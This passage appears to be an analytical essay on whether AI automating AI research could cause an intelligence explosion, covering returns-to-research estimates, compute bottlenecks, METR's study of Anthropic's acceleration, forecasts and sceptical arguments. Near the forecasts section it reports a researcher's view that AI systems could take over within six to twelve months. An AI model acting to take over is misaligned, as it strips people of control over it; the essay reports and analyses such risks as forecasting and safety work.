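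### What the numbers measure

In all these calculations, $A$ is efficiency, not intelligence, so Ord points out that the equation describes an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion. After ten doublings, a laboratory can run 1,024 AI researchers on the hardware that used to run one, but none of them is any cleverer. He considers this a kind of lower bound on progress, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do some of both. The bound doesn't guarantee superintelligence, since having more researchers can't always make up for not having better ones.

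*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in AI efficiency from gains in capability. Greater efficiency works like population growth among automated researchers, while greater capability lets AI do research tasks it could not do before. Modelling both requires a numerical measure of capability, so the paper uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with 50 per cent probability.

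Ord doubts that a time horizon is the right measure of an intelligence explosion. A time horizon resembles the average time between failures, which engineers use to describe a machine's reliability. If a system goes from failing one task in 10 to one in 100 and then one in 1,000, it gets through ten times as many tasks between failures at each step, and if it stopped failing, this number would be infinite. Its success rate would only have risen from 90 per cent to 99, 99.9 and then 100. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be unable to learn a new job.

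Any other measure of intelligence has a related problem. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them. As with chess ratings, the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Genewein and colleagues note that progress would be slow if each equal step in capability took exponentially more effective compute. Each doubling of efficiency would then add the same amount of capability, so ten doublings would be ten equal steps instead of a thousandfold gain. The steps would still come faster and faster if $r$ were above 1.

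Whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on whether we measure a quantity or its logarithm. Whether growth has an asymptote doesn't, because if a quantity rises without limit by a certain date, its logarithm does too. But some measures can stay finite while others go to infinity, and Ord thinks this may be true of intelligence and efficiency. Even unlimited computing power might not make an AI good at work whose quality nobody can score automatically, so efficiency could explode without producing general superintelligence. Growth might also stop at the best that neural networks can do.

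Nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency separate AGI from superintelligence, or whether efficiency gains alone could be enough to get from one to the other. The number of doublings matters as much as $r$. The next table uses the same exponents as the first, for a first doubling that takes six months and computing power that stays constant.

| $r$ | Three doublings (8-fold) | Thirty doublings (a billionfold) |
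|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 years | 49 years |
| 1 | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 1.4 years | 6.5 years |
| 3 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |

If three doublings are enough, superintelligence arrives within two years in every row, including the one where growth slows down. If it takes thirty, superintelligence arrives more than forty years later with an $r$ of 0.8 than with an $r$ of 1.2. Measurements of AI progress are rough, so it could be hard to tell those two values apart.

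## Evidence on whether the conditions for rapid arrival hold

Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI to estimate $r$, the returns to research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and any value in that range would let progress accelerate without more hardware. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues used these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to argue that diminishing returns would probably not prevent such an explosion. Their group includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who had written about the same question in 2025.

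The estimates are less certain than that range suggests. Chan and colleagues give 90 per cent credible intervals, which have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value if the model behind them is right. The intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield, from 0.38 to 2.71 in another and from 1.07 to 3.21 in the third, so only the third lies entirely above 1.

A simplified example shows how such an estimate works and how it can go wrong. Suppose efficiency in a subfield doubled six times while cumulative research effort doubled four times. Then

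$$r = \frac{6}{4} = 1.5$$

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published in each subfield. If people in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their numbers grew faster, effort might have doubled six times, which would make $r$ only 1. Growth in computing power causes a similar problem. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large efficiency gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If two of the six doublings in efficiency depended on bigger computers, $r$ would again be 1.

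The estimates could also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further training or better tools. They also don't account for the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. Ho and Whitfill's exponents average 1.40 for $\lambda$, the benefit of extra researchers, and 1.01 for $\beta$, how quickly ideas get harder to find. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, provided that $r$ stays the same and nothing else slows progress.

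A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the speedup below 2. If both exponents were half as large, $r$ would be unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in pace when AI takes over the research.

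Economists have tested this kind of model only on industries that improve by a few per cent a year, so it may not hold for AI research moving at many times its present speed. $r$ must also eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical and computational limits.

### Computing power for experiments

If AI systems could do research as well as experts, a laboratory would have plenty of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's models.

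Those researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas, usually by training models and comparing the results. How much this would limit them depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Let $L$ be research labour and $C$ the computing power for experiments, each relative to its present level. Economists often describe the speed of progress with a formula such as

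$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{LC}$. The table shows how much faster progress becomes if labour grows while $C$ stays the same.

| Research labour | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
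|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 times | 32 times | 266 times |

In the first column, progress never even doubles in speed, no matter how many researchers there are. In the last column, a laboratory with enough AI researchers could make very rapid progress using the chips it already has.

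Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to find out which case is closer to the truth. Their answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models. If small experiments remain informative, labour can replace computing power fairly well. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier runs grow, the data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

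Better algorithms would not remove this bottleneck by themselves. A laboratory might have enough computing power for 100 experiments, each 1 per cent of the size of its largest training run. If its algorithms became eight times as efficient, and researchers could still learn what they needed from experiments of the old size, it could run 800 of them. But if it trained a model that was effectively eight times as large, and the experiments had to grow in proportion, it could still run only 100.

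There is some evidence that AI research needs large experiments, and some that small ones can replace them. The transformer's advantage is hard to see in small models, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments might have rejected the design. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models by training a series of much smaller ones and extending the trend. AI researchers might improve these predictions or simply choose better experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and limited computing power seems to me a more serious obstacle than diminishing returns.

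### Data, training time and the remaining tasks

Models also need data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can instead learn by practicing on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research partly fits this description, because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Biology often depends on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world, so a system could become an extraordinary AI researcher long before it was a general superintelligence.

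Developers can avoid some of the wait for retraining from scratch by repeatedly improving a finished model with further training. Nobody knows how much they can improve it this way before they need to train a new one.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A theoretical study by Davidson and three economists found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth despite bottlenecks. The study doesn't show which tasks will remain or how soon AI will be able to do them.

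### The slower loops through hardware

Everything so far concerns the software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, data and code that run on existing chips. Forethought, the research group that studied retraining, distinguishes this loop from two slower ones. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it also takes over chip production, including building the factories.

A laboratory can use an improved AI system to help develop the next one almost immediately, but new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI already helps design chips, but Chan and colleagues mention automated chip production only as something better robots might make possible.

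The hardware loops still matter because they could supply the computing power that the software loop lacks. If $r$ is 0.8, software efficiency eventually doubles four times for each doubling of computing power. A laboratory that doubled its computing power every two years would then multiply its AI labour by 32 every two years.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Claude's share of code contributions in September was over 90 per cent, according to the company's October securities filing.

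Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic's estimate for research as a whole is much lower. By August, Claude was leading an estimated 26 per cent of the company's research and development, with people supervising only at a high level. The figure was about 1 per cent early in the year. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an error in how those models judge their work would affect it.

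More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, since many of the programs may not be worth running. Choosing good research projects may also be harder to automate than carrying them out. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted the results of research ideas better than experts did. But that work tested ideas whose success a benchmark could measure, so it is weak evidence about projects whose value is harder to judge.

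Staff surveys are another weak source of evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a survey in a report on the risks of automated research. It criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

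### What METR measured at Anthropic

In November, METR published a much more direct study of the pace of research at one company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

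METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. This number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

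The result depends on which models and methods are used. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

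*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) explains that the public models alone could show a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The newer, unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

Such an index has no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points a year doesn't necessarily mean twice the progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the tests consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they provide little evidence about messier work.

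METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its overall conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

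*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a slightly different impression. In it, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of 2 as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

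### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

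1. Effective compute grows through both hardware and algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and hardware keeps to its old trend, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments keeps to its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
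3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She suggests about ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, but METR's criticism of staff surveys is a reason to give the match little weight. The second step is also questionable because Anthropic may have greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments.

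Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes that objection. If AI helps researchers to produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain, measured in doublings. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that share gives 44 per cent for AI labour. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

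If nearly half of the speed-up depends on buying ever more chips, the process is less able to sustain itself than METR's headline figure suggests. That dependence is consistent with METR's finding about *training* compute, the computing power that goes into the models themselves. AI may still be important, since the company might not have bought the extra computing power without it.

### Forecasts and their revisions

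METR's result surprised many forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on automation. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and AI might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

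Other people now expect superintelligence sooner than they did before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI progress would be smooth, now expects very rapid progress very soon. He thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause until they have better alignment and security.

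Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress shows that AI can speed up research, but determining whether the speed-up compounds requires measuring it several times.

An earlier kind of extrapolation gave slightly later dates. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extend the newer trend and find that by mid-2028 AI would complete research projects lasting several months. They expect much more automation over the next few years and think full automation within that time deserves to be taken seriously.

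Their tenfold acceleration would mean that a year of progress at today's pace took about five weeks. The 17 months before reaching that rate would contain nine doublings, or about 40 months of progress at today's pace. With the same exponents, the curve would reach infinity about two months after reaching that rate, which no real system could do. The following year would therefore not necessarily bring ten years of progress. The model supports a forecast of roughly three years of progress in a year and a half, but it is little help in predicting what happens afterwards.

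### The case for slower change

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known sceptical case. It compares AI with electricity and the internet. After researchers invent a method, companies still have to build useful products from it, and people and institutions then have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because their owners had to redesign the buildings.

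This argument is most convincing about AI's effects on the economy. A laboratory that uses AI to improve AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt it, and Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude very quickly. So the economy could change slowly while the systems inside a laboratory improve fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more relevant to superintelligence where the missing knowledge lies outside the laboratory. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and a system may have to learn it by doing the work and seeing what goes wrong. A general superintelligence would need such knowledge in every domain where people have it. Faster research can shorten that learning by finding better ways to generalise from a few examples, but the system would still have to wait for real-world results.

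Companies might also decide to slow down, which would be one of Chalmers's defeaters. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He made this appeal while METR was at the company measuring its acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

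### Telling a speed-up from a self-sustaining process

If AI doubles the pace of software progress, the first few months will look the same whether the boost is one-off or the process sustains itself. After a one-off boost, software efficiency that used to double every 12 months will keep doubling every six. If the process sustains itself, with the average exponents that Ho and Whitfill found, the next doublings will take six months, then 4.6, then 3.5.

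Shrinking doubling times wouldn't settle the question either, because a company can also speed up progress by hiring people and buying chips. The decisive test is whether the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising while human labour and computing power stay constant.

A laboratory could directly test whether AI progress speeds itself up by giving each new AI system the same computing power, human help and number of weeks to improve the best training method known at the time. If each system achieved a larger percentage improvement than its predecessor, progress would be speeding itself up. If the improvements stayed the same size, growth would be steady. If they shrank, ideas would be getting harder to find faster than the systems were getting better at research. The test would have to include improvements that work in frontier models, since gains in small models might not carry over.

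Broader indicators, such as revenue, can mislead. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic's share of revenue increased. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant.

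*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most capability tests cover software engineering rather than the choice of research ideas, and that high scores may not translate into faster work. The paper recommends that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how much computing power goes to each purpose, and how research spending is split between equipment and people.

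Outsiders would need such figures to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. Anthropic let METR see some of them. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.
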